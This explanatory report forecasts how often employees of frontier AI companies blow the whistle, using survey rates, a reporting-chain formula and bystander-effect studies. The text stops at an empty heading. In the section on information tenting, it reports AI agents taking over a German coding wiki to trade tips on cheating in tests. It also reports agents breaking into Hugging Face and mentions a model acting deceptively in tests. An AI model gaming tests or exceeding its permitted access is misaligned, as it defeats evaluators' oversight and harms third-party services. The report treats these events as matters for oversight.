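# Predicting whistleblowing by employees of frontier AI companies

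## What is being predicted, and for whom

Whistleblowing is when someone who works or used to work at an organisation discloses wrongdoing there to a person or body that may be able to act on it. Social scientists have systematically studied whistleblowers, including nurses, auditors, engineers and civil servants, since the 1980s. Frontier AI companies, the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are a new setting for this subject. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

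Employees of frontier AI companies often learn of a hazard before anyone outside can. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, described "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry and listed whistleblower protection, outside testing and public reporting as ways to reduce it. How much whistleblower protection would reduce this opacity depends on how many employees report dangers or misconduct and how much changes as a result.

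### Whistleblowing, leaking, resigning and signing

The usual definition of whistleblowing comes from Near and Miceli's 1985 article *Organizational Dissidence*. Current or former members of an organisation blow the whistle when they disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to people or organisations that may be able to act. The definition covers more than lawbreaking, which matters here because many of the dangers that worry AI employees involve no illegal conduct.

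Near and Miceli use "illegitimate" in a technical sense taken from the sociologist Max Weber. A practice is legitimate when members and society accept that the organisation has the authority to do it. An engineer who discloses that the company skipped a safety test it had publicly promised to run is blowing the whistle, while one who tells the company to spend more on safety research is making a suggestion. Many AI cases will fall in between, since a quick release looks like an ordinary business decision to one colleague and like a danger to the public to another. Near and Miceli conceded that illegitimacy depends on who is judging, so two careful people who count the same year's cases will probably arrive at different totals.

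They also required that the whistleblower lack the authority to stop the practice, so a head of safety who vetoes a release has not blown the whistle. People whose job is to find problems can still qualify. Near and Miceli counted internal auditors, and by the same reasoning a tester who looks for dangerous behaviour in models can be a whistleblower when she takes a finding to someone with the power to act.

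Scholars have disagreed about whether whistleblowing includes complaints made inside the organisation, and some reserve the word for people who go outside. Near and Miceli included both, reasoning that any report shows that someone knows of the wrongdoing and means to stop it. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* uses separate names for the two and states that the great majority of reports are internal and never become public. People often take the same concern to both kinds of recipient. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, traced 30 well-known whistleblowers and found that half made their first report to an outside party, while over 80 per cent made their last report to one. Because one person can report the same concern several times, a count of reports will exceed a count of people.

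Leaking means passing on any confidential information without permission, so it can overlap with whistleblowing. An employee who tells a journalist the confidential date of a product launch has leaked but not blown the whistle. If she gives the journalist evidence of a concealed accident, she has done both.

Resignation is what the economist Albert Hirschman called exit, as opposed to voice, the attempt to change things by speaking up. Near and Miceli classed whistleblowing as voice. According to Infobae's *cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026), one of OpenAI's safety managers resigned in October 2026 and warned that the company's internal culture was broken. Resigning with a public warning like this combines exit and voice, but it is whistleblowing only if the warning discloses a particular practice.

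Open letters are closer to protest than to whistleblowing. *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters* (De Maria, 2008) separates the two and divides protest into protest inside the organisation and protest in public. Its example of whistleblowing is Susan Ray, who reported a nurse's conduct towards disturbed patients to her Canadian hospital and, when that had no result, to the professional regulator. She disclosed a specific practice to a body that could deal with it. The "Right to Warn" letter that AI employees published in 2024 asked mainly for the freedom to make such disclosures. Leaks, public resignations and open letters should be counted separately and left out of a forecast of whistleblowing unless they also disclose a practice to someone who could act.

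### Why a count of reports is not enough

If a company receives no reports in a year, there may have been nothing that anyone ought to report, or forty people may have seen something and all kept quiet. A rise in reports is just as hard to interpret, because it may come from more wrongdoing or from a new hotline that employees trust.

The more useful quantity is uptake, the share of people who saw something reportable and then reported it. Uptake is hard to measure because nobody keeps a record of those who said nothing. Beri and Baker drew their cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, so their sample left out reports that failed and wrongdoing that nobody reported. They tried to compensate by noting what they could find about colleagues who had stayed silent, but that information was too sparse to publish as data. A sample like theirs can be used to study what whistleblowers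 went through, but not to estimate how rare they are.

Impact, the other quantity, is what changed because of a report. If a company had already scheduled a repair, even an accurate and courageous report about the fault has no impact. A single report may stop a release while ten others achieve nothing. Measuring impact requires a judgement about what would have happened without the report, so estimates of it will always be less certain than estimates of uptake.

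### The reporting chain

A report changes something only if several steps all succeed. Multiplying them gives a simple forecast:

**expected effective reports = N × j × r × a × c**

- N is the number of people who see the matter.
- j is the share of them who judge it reportable.
- r is the share of those who then report it.
- a is the share of reports that reach someone able to act.
- c is the share of those on which the recipient acts.

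Each share applies only to what remains after the previous step. The formula extends Near and Miceli's account, in which every case passes through four decisions. The observer decides whether the activity is wrongful (j) and whether to report it (r). The organisation decides whether to halt the activity (c, when the organisation itself is the recipient) and whether to punish the person who reported it. The product leaves out punishment because it comes too late to affect that report, though it lowers r for later reports among everyone who saw it.

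Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 people at a company see a test result suggesting that a model is dangerous. Half of them, 20, judge it reportable. One in five of those speaks up, which makes 4 reports. Half of the reports, 2, reach someone able to act, and recipients act on a quarter of the reports that reach them. The expected number of effective reports is 0.5.

In a second invented example, only 20 people see the result, half of them again judge it reportable, and two in five of those report it. The company still receives 4 reports, although its employees are twice as willing to make them. If all 4 reach someone able to act, and recipients act on half, the expected number of effective reports is 2, four times the earlier figure.

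In the original example, if the test result really was reportable, uptake was 4 in 40, or 10 per cent. But surveys usually ask people whether they saw misconduct, and the 20 who did not recognise it as such would answer no, so a survey would find an uptake of 4 in 20, or 20 per cent. This gap is small where wrongdoing is easy to recognise, but it could be very large for an ambiguous result from a model test.

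With an expectation of 0.5 effective reports, the chance of at least one depends on whether the forty people act independently. Each has a 1 in 80 chance of making an effective report. If their choices and the results are independent, the chance of at least one effective report is about 40 per cent. If they all act alike and meet the same response, because they share a manager and take their cue from one another, it falls to 1 in 80. Colleagues on a small team are unlikely to be independent.

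The five terms are not independent of each other either. Near and Miceli cited a US Merit Systems Protection Board survey of federal employees in which about 80 per cent of respondents named effectiveness as one of the two most important considerations in deciding whether to report, and about 40 per cent named protection from retaliation. People who expect recipients to do nothing are less likely to speak, so a low c also lowers r. A forecaster who overestimates one will tend to overestimate the other, and the errors multiply.

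### The workforce in late 2026

Anthropic has the best-documented headcount, because it sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to file a prospectus. It employed about 5,300 people on 30 September, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. OpenAI remains private, and Infobae reports that it has 4,000 employees. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, and the 22,000 employees that Tiền Phong's *Mỹ* reports for SpaceX include its rocket engineers. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are also part of companies that report their workforce as a whole, so no comparable figure exists for the people who build their models.

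Frontier AI companies are young organisations. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported that OpenAI had 770 employees and Anthropic had 300 in late 2023. Even if nobody had left Anthropic since the end of 2024, about 82 per cent of its staff in September 2026 would have been there for 21 months or less. Frontier AI companies are also small compared with the employers in the older evidence. The median organisation in Beri and Baker's sample had about 38,000 employees.

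Far fewer people matter for the first term of the chain than these totals suggest. OpenAI's London office, for instance, includes sales, marketing and government-affairs staff. The companies do not publish how many employees work on safety, or how many can open the results of a dangerous-capability test, so any figure for N in a forecast is a guess. N may not rise much as headcount grows. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports from the prospectus that Anthropic increasingly uses its model Claude to automate evaluations and safety audits, work that more people would otherwise see.

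Some of the people who see results are not employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes an arrangement in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) examine the company's models and safeguards, with a secure environment on site. An OpenAI employee who takes a concern to one of these assessors is making an external report, even if they do so on site.

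Shares make up more of employees' pay than salary at both companies with usable figures. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 staff that year and staff costs of £258 million. Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* calculates from the same accounts that about two-thirds of pay was in shares. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* gives nearly the same proportion for Anthropic's personnel costs in its latest quarter. Both share figures measure the expense the companies recorded, not what employees could spend.

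These shares normally vest, meaning that an employee earns a grant in instalments by staying. Someone who leaves one year into a grant that vests evenly over four keeps a quarter and normally loses the rest. The grant may consist of stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, or restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares later. At the end of September, options that had already vested accounted for about three-fifths of the paper gains on all Anthropic's employee options, based on figures in The Business Times, and the rest still depended on employees staying.

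Vested shares are hard to sell while a company is private. Staff wait for the company to arrange a sale, often called a tender offer, in which investors or the company itself buy their shares at a set price. OpenAI's current and former staff sold shares this way in October 2025, and Anthropic's did in April 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, citing the prospectus. After a listing, staff can sell more freely, but in stages. Anthropic's staff, except the founders, could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day of trading and may sell up to another 35 per cent after the company publishes its annual results. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that his company would not list in 2026.

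Confidentiality agreements forbid employees to disclose their company's private information. Non-disparagement agreements forbid them to criticise the company, and can apply even when the criticism is true and based on public facts. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe OpenAI's use of non-disparagement agreements until 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign a lifelong one, which put his vested shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Frontier AI companies do not publish their standard contracts, and outsiders know the terms mainly from people who objected to them.

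Employees of frontier AI companies differ in four ways from the hospital, government and corporate staff who supply most of the evidence on whistleblowing. Few people know about any one hazard, so few could report it, and the employer can more easily work out who did. Shares make up much of their pay, and a dispute with the company may put those shares at risk. Many believe in their employer's stated purpose, which might lead them to speak out or to keep a problem inside the company. Anthropic's stated purpose, for example, is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit (*Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Some hold visas that tie their right to remain in the country to their job.

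## Reporting rates in other workplaces and how far they carry over

Most estimates of how many people report wrongdoing come from surveys that ask a large sample of employees whether they saw wrongdoing in the past year and, if so, what they did about it. These estimates correspond to r in the reporting chain, the share of people who report something they have already judged reportable.

### Surveys of employees

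One of the best-documented reporting rates is for federal employees in the United States. *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) compares surveys from 1992 and 2010 by the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency that hears federal employees' appeals and studies the civil service. The board drew both samples at random from the government's personnel records. In 1992, 13,432 people answered, 64 per cent of those who received the questionnaire, and in 2010 about 42,000 answered, or 58 per cent. The board asked whether they had personally observed, or obtained direct evidence of, illegal or wasteful activity involving their agency in the past 12 months. The share who said yes fell from 17.7 per cent in 1992 to 11.1 per cent in 2010.

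Of the people who saw something, 39.8 per cent in 1992 and 35.0 per cent in 2010 said that they had not reported it. The board counted telling anyone at all as reporting, so the other 65 per cent in 2010 were not necessarily all whistleblowers. About 36 per cent had told a co-worker and 21 per cent a relative or friend, who could usually do nothing about it, while 33 per cent had told their immediate supervisor. Respondents could name several people, and the breakdown does not show how far these groups overlap, so the share who told someone able to act was somewhere between 33 and 65 per cent.

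Far fewer went outside their agency. In 2010, 1.8 per cent of those who saw wrongdoing told a member of Congress or congressional staff, 1.5 per cent told a law enforcement official, and 1.1 per cent told the Office of Special Counsel, the agency that receives disclosures from federal whistleblowers. Another 0.6 per cent told the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor), 0.6 per cent told the news media, and 0.6 per cent told an advocacy group. Some people probably told more than one of these, so the share who went outside was between 1.8 and 6.2 per cent. Separately, 5.1 per cent told their agency's inspector general, a watchdog inside the agency.

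Much of the wrongdoing these employees saw was ordinary. About 58 per cent said the most serious case they had observed was some form of waste, most often a badly managed programme. The figures are also old. The board surveyed 14,000 federal employees in 2016, when 46 per cent knew of violations of the government's personnel rules, up from 34 per cent in 2010, according to the Whistleblowers Blog's *Growing number of federal employees report an increase in discrimination*.

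For private companies, the longest series is the Global Business Ethics Survey, which the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US non-profit, has run since 1994. The latest US results, in *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2024), come from 2,845 employees of for-profit businesses surveyed through online panels between August 2022 and January 2023, with answers weighted to match the US workforce. Forty-six per cent had observed misconduct, and 64 per cent of those had reported it. The worldwide version, *The Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023), covers 75,495 employees in 42 countries. In the median country 65 per cent had observed misconduct, and the median reporting rate was 72 per cent.

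The reporting rate depends heavily on how the question is worded. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2021), 86 per cent of US employees who saw misconduct in 2020 had reported it, up from 69 per cent in 2017. The 2024 edition gives 71 per cent for 2020 and 75 per cent for 2017, which turns a 17-point rise into a 4-point fall. The earlier edition used a single general question about misconduct, whereas the initiative now combines answers about specific acts. A list of acts probably reminds people of minor incidents that they never thought worth reporting. A change of a few points from one edition to the next is therefore weak evidence of whether employees have become braver.

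The polling company Gallup found a lower rate. In May 2024 it asked 21,543 US employees whether they had seen, or had first-hand knowledge of, unethical behaviour by colleagues or their manager in the past year. Kemp's *Most Unethical Behavior Goes Unreported and Unresolved* reports that 23 per cent said they had, and 43 per cent of those said they had reported it.

| Survey | People who answered | Saw wrongdoing in the past year | Of those, reported it | Reported it, per 1,000 employees |
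|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, 2010 | about 42,000 federal employees | 11.1% | 33–65% | 37–72 |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 2022–23 | 2,845 employees of US businesses | 46% | 64% | 294 |
| Kemp (Gallup), 2024 | 21,543 US employees | 23% | 43% | 99 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Its highest value is about eight times its lowest, mainly because the surveys differ in how many people saw anything wrong. The share of those people who reported it varies much less, between a third and two-thirds. A forecaster can therefore use the share who report with more confidence than the number of reports. All three surveys rely on people's own accounts, and some who stayed silent may not want to admit it, so the true shares are probably lower.

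### What people say they would do

A poll asking AI employees whether they would report a danger would overstate how many would actually do so. In 2024 Ethisphere, a company that assesses corporate ethics, found that 93 per cent of employees would be willing to report misconduct but only 50 per cent of those who had directly observed it had done so, according to the accounting firm EY. Ethisphere's later *When Retaliation Silences Speak-Up Culture* puts these figures at more than 85 per cent and less than half. Wetherell and Pendell of Gallup write in *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior* that employees overwhelmingly plan to report unethical behaviour, but only 40 per cent of those who knew of any had reported it.

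Part of this gap between intended and actual reporting arises because any employee can say whether they would report misconduct, but only those who saw it can say whether they did. Those who saw it are more likely to work in places where reporting is hard. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative found that 87 per cent of employees in companies with a weak ethical culture had observed misconduct, against 18 per cent in companies with a strong one. Employees in strong cultures who saw misconduct were 54 per cent more likely to report it. So even if everyone predicted their own behaviour perfectly, the share of the whole workforce who said they would report misconduct would exceed the reporting rate among those who saw it.

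Stated intentions are also a poor guide to what makes people report. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran's 2005 meta-analysis found that characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to intended reporting than to actual reporting. So if AI researchers who read an invented scenario are much more willing to report when it includes a legal guarantee against dismissal, a real guarantee would probably have a smaller effect.

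The gap between intention and action should carry over to frontier AI companies. Imagining a report carries no risk in any industry, and AI employees, who may have valuable shares to lose, have no obvious advantage in predicting whether they would actually make one. A forecaster who has only a poll of intentions should start by halving the figure, since Ethisphere found that 93 per cent of employees said they would report but the actual reporting rate was 50 per cent.

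### What famous cases can and cannot show

Case studies show what whistleblowers have in common in far more detail than a survey can. Beri and Baker took their 30 cases from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a Washington organisation that works with whistleblowers. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, press reports and academic work. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, with 53 per cent involving companies and 43 per cent government bodies. Fraud was the most common wrongdoing, at 23 per cent, followed by safety violations at 20 per cent.

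The typical whistleblower was a well-educated man in his mid-forties, and at least 90 per cent of whistleblowers were employees of the organisation at fault. The median organisation had about 38,000 employees, but this figure is approximate because Beri and Baker had exact headcounts for only nine cases and estimated 16 more from size bands. The median of the nine exact figures is about 27,000.

At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers (87 per cent) acted partly from moral motives, and Beri and Baker could not tell in the other four cases. Eight (27 per cent) had a financial motive and at least ten had a grudge, usually alongside a moral motive. The financial figure probably understates how strongly money could motivate whistleblowers, because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker compared several points of view on each case to try to correct for whistleblowers'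 flattering accounts of themselves, but this can only partly correct a story that someone has told for years.

Only four of the listed whistleblowers (13 per cent) are known to have sought anonymity. Beri and Baker doubt that this holds for whistleblowers in general. Journalists prefer stories with a named person, so people who stay anonymous are less likely to become well known and appear on a list. Among the federal employees who told someone what they had seen in 2010, 57.5 per cent said nobody had identified them as the source.

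We can't tell from the 87 per cent whether moral conviction makes people report, because the figure covers only people who did. Suppose that 1,000 people see serious wrongdoing and 100 report it, 87 of them with a moral conviction that it must stop. If 870 of the 1,000 shared that conviction, 10 per cent of them reported, as did 10 per cent of the rest (13 of 130), so conviction made no difference. If only 300 shared it, 29 per cent of them reported, against about 2 per cent of the rest (13 of 700), so conviction made a large difference. A study of only the 100 whistleblowers would find 87 per cent in both cases.

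Beri and Baker's sample cannot show how rare whistleblowers are. It also cannot show how often they succeed, because it contains only cases in which the whistleblower eventually succeeded.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales used a broader sample in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), examining who had brought to light the reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators all mattered more than the investors, auditors and securities regulators whom people usually expect to catch fraud. Employees were much more prominent in health care than in other industries. The government pays for much of American health care, and the False Claims Act allows a private person to sue on its behalf over fraud and keep part of the money recovered. Dyck, Morse and Zingales concluded that money helps to explain why employees come forward. This is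 compatible with Beri and Baker's finding on moral motives, because a reward can persuade someone who already objects to a fraud that they can afford to report it. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, all of whom stood to receive between 15 and 25 per cent of any recovery, and whose leading motives were integrity, justice and altruism.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales could study only frauds that had been discovered, so their work measures the share of discoveries made by employees, not the share of employees who report. The effect of money on reporting depends on there being a fine or recovery to share. A researcher who reports that her company cheated a government customer might qualify for a reward, but if she reports that a model is dangerous, there may be no money to recover. The finding about money therefore carries over to AI companies only where a law rewards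 reports of the kind of wrongdoing involved.

### Reports of hazards

Many of the dangers that worry AI employees resemble safety hazards more than fraud, because nobody has yet been harmed and the evidence is technical. Nuclear power and aviation are closer comparisons in this respect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission records allegations, which are concerns about safety or compliance that workers and others bring to it. In aviation, a 2000 law known as AIR21 protects airline employees who report safety violations and lets those who believe their employer punished them for it complain to the Department of Labor.

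Neither record is enough to calculate uptake, because neither counts the workers who saw a hazard and kept quiet. Complaints under AIR21 are an even less direct measure, since they come only from employees who say they suffered retaliation.

In the 2010 federal survey, 4.6 per cent of those who had seen wrongdoing said the most serious example was a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That is about 5 in every 1,000 federal employees. If they reported as often as everyone else who saw wrongdoing, roughly 1.7 to 3.3 in every 1,000 employees told someone able to act.

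This rate is unlikely to carry over to frontier AI companies. Federal employees work in thousands of offices, hospitals and bases, each with its own hazards, so the number who see a hazard in a given year is fairly steady. At an AI company many people work on the same few models, so dozens of them may see the same serious hazard in one week, while in most years perhaps nobody sees one.

Company hotline records give a reporting rate per worker that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. *Whistleblower erwarten einen Dialog*, published in November 2026 by the reporting-software firm SpeakUp, analyses 41,170 confidential reports. SpeakUp's clients received 8.8 reports a year per 1,000 employees. The rate was 28.4 at organisations with fewer than 1,000 staff and 7.3 at those with 10,000 or more. It varied even more by industry, from 2.2 in telecommunications and media to 21.9 in professional and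 business services.

At the average rate, a company with Anthropic's 5,300 employees would receive about 47 hotline reports a year. The figure would be about 12 at the rate of the lowest industry and about 116 at the rate of the highest. Just over half of the reports that SpeakUp could categorise concerned the treatment of people at work, such as harassment and discrimination, so a large number of reports at an AI company would not mean that its models were dangerous. Hotline counts also leave out what employees tell their managers directly. In Gallup's survey, half of the people who had reported unethical behaviour went to their manager first.

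### Three tests for carrying a finding over

Three questions help to decide whether a finding from another workplace applies to frontier AI companies:

- Is the same cause at work? A finding about theft by a colleague may not apply to a product launch that the whole management supports.
- Does the size of the effect depend on a feature that differs? Fear of dismissal may reduce reporting everywhere, but by more where dismissal costs an employee millions.
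- Did the researchers select the sample on the outcome? If they looked only at people who reported, or only at reports that succeeded, they cannot say how common either is.

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's 64 per cent is a good figure to test them on because it is recent and easy to misuse. The initiative surveyed employees whether or not they had reported anything, so it did not select on the outcome. It surveyed only people currently in work, so it missed anyone who had reported, lost their job and not found another. That probably makes little difference to a rate based on more than a thousand people who saw misconduct. A larger problem is that the 64 per cent, like r, leaves out people who saw misconduct but did not recognise it, so it overstates uptake.

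Whether the same cause applies to AI employees depends on what they see. The survey counts acts that employees considered violations of the law or their organisation's standards. Someone who reports a theft or a false expense claim can point to a rule, and can usually expect that a manager somewhere wants to know. Much the same is true of an AI employee who discovers that colleagues skipped a safety test required by company policy. An employee who believes that a lawful release is dangerous has no rule to point to, and the people who would receive the report may have approved the release. The 64 per cent figure provides no evidence about how likely that employee is to report.

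For broken rules, the cause is similar but the size may differ. Reporting rates vary widely by rank. In the initiative's 2020 survey, which used the older and more general question, 95 per cent of top managers who saw misconduct reported it, against 64 per cent of employees with no management role. Gallup found a smaller gap in the same direction, with rates of 55 per cent for leaders and managers and 39 per cent for everyone else. Researchers and engineers without a management role are likely to be among the first to see a bad test result.

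Employees who knew of their company's ethics programme and saw most of the signs that it worked were also 2.7 times as likely to report as those who knew of no programme. This is a correlation, and companies with good programmes may differ in other ways. But frontier AI companies have grown so fast that many of their staff have had little time to learn whom to tell or to see what happened to people who reported.

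The most important difference is probably how easily wrongdoing can be proved. In 2010 the Merit Systems Protection Board asked federal employees what would affect their decision to report wrongdoing. Seventy-four per cent cited concern about whether they had enough proof, and 58 per cent cited concern that the matter might not be serious enough. Only 37 per cent cited fear of being suspended, demoted or fired. A missing laptop is easy to prove, but a test result showing that a model behaved deceptively in 3 per cent of trials can be disputed, and the colleagues best placed to dispute it may be more senior than the person who noticed it.

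All of these differences lower the rate. However, 97 per cent of the federal employees said that a danger to people's lives would be important to their decision. People may not do what they say they would, but this is a reason not to go below the surveys' range. For internal reports of broken company rules, r is probably between 33 and 64 per cent, and more likely in the lower half. In the earlier invented example, in which 20 people judge a test result reportable, this means 7 to 13 internal reports instead of the 4 assumed.

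External reports need a separate rate. If AI employees reported externally as often as the federal employees of 2010, 1.8 to 6.2 per cent of the 20 would do so, or 0.4 to 1.2 people. The chance of at least one external report would be between 30 and 72 per cent if they decided independently, and lower if they tended to follow one another's decisions.

The 64 per cent result carries over to internal reports of broken rules, though its size differs. It is unlikely to carry over to external reports, and it is untested for hazards that break no rule.

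## How few people know, and what that does to reporting

Many hazards at a frontier AI company probably have fewer than the 20 witnesses assumed in the earlier examples, because the companies restrict who can see their most sensitive work.

### Who sees what

OpenAI employees can open only the projects for which they have clearance, a practice called information tenting, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which draws on a Financial Times report. Employees developing the o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the practice separates even senior staff from one another. Tenting is meant to keep rivals and foreign governments from copying the models, but it also reduces the number of employees who could notice a danger.

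An employee can know that an unreleased model exists without knowing how it performed on a test of dangerous capabilities. Those results probably reach the team that ran the test, the people who decide on release, and few others. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a gap in knowledge between the people who carry out a company's safety framework (its published policy for managing severe risks) and almost everyone else, including board members and senior managers. A director who votes on a release may therefore know less about it than a junior tester.

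Just as few people may know about a security incident. From late May 2026, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, and used it to exchange tips on cheating in tests, according to Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* (2026). Outside researchers discovered this in August from what the agents had written on the site. OpenAI officials had already known for weeks and kept quiet, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026) says they had known for months in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. Some employees reportedly wanted to investigate more closely, but colleagues, including the company's lawyers, resisted. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation.

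Outside evaluators add witnesses only to what the company shows them. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company gave two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, six days of access, and critics said that METR had received too little time and information. Homewood and colleagues recommend that companies choose what to share with reviewers and log which files they open. These precautions protect trade secrets but also make it easy to trace a disclosure to a reviewer. However, employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. Contractors who write and grade training examples are also outsiders, but most of them probably see individual answers rather than safety test results.

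### The chance that anyone reports

Suppose that n people know of a hazard and each has the same chance p of reporting it. In the reporting chain, p is j × r. Each person stays silent with probability 1 − p. If they decide independently, all of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

**chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

The chance p that any one person who knows of a hazard reports it externally is probably a few per cent at most. If half of those who see a hazard judge it reportable, and between 1.8 and 6.2 per cent of those report it externally, as in the federal survey, p is between 0.9 and 3.1 per cent. With p at 2 per cent, the chance of at least one external report is about 10 per cent when 5 people know, 40 per cent when 25 know and 98 per cent when 200 know.

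Nobody has published a measurement of p for AI employees. AIWI, a non-profit that works on employee protections in AI, has developed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The survey's page showed no results as of June 2026.

Having few witnesses matters much less for internal reports. If half of the witnesses judge a matter reportable and 33 to 64 per cent of those report it internally, each witness has about a 16 to 32 per cent chance of reporting. With only five witnesses, the chance of at least one internal report is then 59 to 85 per cent. Restricting access is therefore much more likely to keep a hazard from the public than from a manager.

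These figures hold only if people decide independently. Suppose instead that in half of all teams each member has a 4 per cent chance of reporting externally, perhaps because a respected colleague has spoken up before, and in the other half nobody would ever report. The average is still 2 per cent. If the 25 people who know are all in one team, the chance of at least one report is 64 per cent in the first kind of team and zero in the second, or 32 per cent overall. If 200 people in one team know, the overall chance is 50 per cent, and adding more people could not raise it further. A hazard known to five people in each of five teams is therefore more likely to be reported than one known to 25 people in the same team.

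### Leaving it to somebody else

The formula also assumes that p stays the same however many people know. Psychologists have found in many experiments that people are less likely to help when others could help too, which they call diffusion of responsibility or the bystander effect. If p falls fast enough as n rises, a group could be less likely to produce a report than a single witness.

Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019), in *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, used a game played for money to test whether people report less when someone else could report instead. One player proposed how to divide a pot among the others, and only one or two of them (the insiders) knew how large the pot was. Insiders had a selfish reason to reveal that a pot was small, because outsiders might otherwise reject an offer that looked unfair, but they could gain nothing by revealing that it was large.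 About 60 per cent of insiders blew the whistle when nobody else could. With a second insider, the share fell to 20 per cent for large pots but did not fall for small ones. If two insiders each report 20 per cent of the time, independently, at least one reports only 36 per cent of the time, so when the pot was large, outsiders were better off with one insider than with two.

An AI employee who warns of a danger usually gains nothing personally, which makes the large pot the closer comparison. But the result depends on how willing people are to begin with. In *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, Campos-Mercade (2020) gave one, two or three players €10 each and let any of them pay €3 to guarantee €5 to another person. He first recorded who paid when they were the only one who could, then told players whether most of their pool had done so. Players who had paid when alone were less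 likely to pay in a group if they knew that most of the others had too, presumably because they expected someone else to do it. A single player was more likely than a group to provide the €5 when most of the pool were payers, but less likely when few were.

Campos-Mercade then checked this against 80 earlier experiments on whether bystanders help a person in need. A group was more likely to produce help in 48 of them, and a lone bystander in 32. The lone bystander tended to do better when more than about 80 per cent of people would help if alone. That threshold varies, since Choo and colleagues found the lone insider more reliable at 60 per cent.

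External reports from AI companies are far below either figure. If a person who alone knew of a hazard had a 2 per cent chance of reporting it externally, a group of 25 would be less likely to produce a report only if each member's chance fell below 0.08 per cent, a 25-fold drop. Choo and colleagues measured a threefold drop, though they tested no group larger than two. The table applies a threefold drop to larger groups and compares it with the effect of silent teams.

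| People who know | Independent, p = 2% | One team: half of teams at 4%, half at 0% | Independent, p cut to 0.67% by diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 3% |
| 25 | 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 200 | 98% | 50% | 74% |

Diffusion could therefore cut the chance of a report substantially, but in every column more witnesses are still better than fewer.

Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior* describes contrasting evidence from outside the laboratory, a study of 219 street disputes recorded by security cameras in Lancaster, Amsterdam and Cape Town. Bystanders intervened in almost every case, and were more likely to do so when there were more of them. However, people in a street can see whether anyone has stepped in. An AI employee whose colleagues report confidentially, or work on projects closed to her, may not know who else has seen the problem or whether anyone has reported it, and can easily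 assume that somebody has.

Loyalty to a group affects reporting, as does the group's size. Carnegie Mellon University's *In Organizations, Group Dynamics Influence Individuals’ Likelihood of Blowing the Whistle* (2022) describes a study in which people in cohesive groups were less likely to report wrongdoers inside the group and more likely to report those outside it. A close-knit safety team might readily report that a product team had skipped a test, but keep quiet about a mistake in its own evaluation.

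### What small expert teams do better

Members of a small team of specialists can recognise a danger that most employees would miss and check each other's interpretation of it, an advantage that the bystander experiments leave out. Miceli and Near surveyed nearly 8,600 randomly selected employees of 15 organisations for *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (1985). Those who had seen wrongdoing were more likely to report it if it was serious and if they had convincing evidence. The employees judged the evidence themselves, and some may have found it more convincing after deciding to report, so the effect of evidence may be smaller than it looks.

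Beri and Baker found that at least 90 per cent of the famous whistleblowers they studied had complete knowledge of the wrongdoing, meaning that they understood its general scope and nature. This suggests that an employee who can see only one piece of a problem is unlikely to blow the whistle, and information tenting leaves many employees in that position. However, the sample included only whistleblowers, so it cannot prove that complete knowledge matters.

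Five experts would each need a 9.6 per cent chance of reporting to match the 40 per cent chance of a report from 25 people at 2 per cent each. Better evidence alone is unlikely to make people nearly five times as willing to report externally, since the federal employees who had seen wrongdoing and thought it worth mentioning to a colleague still rarely went outside their agency. Expertise is more likely to help with internal reports, because many more people are already willing to make them and the usual obstacle is doubt about the evidence.

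### The suspect pool

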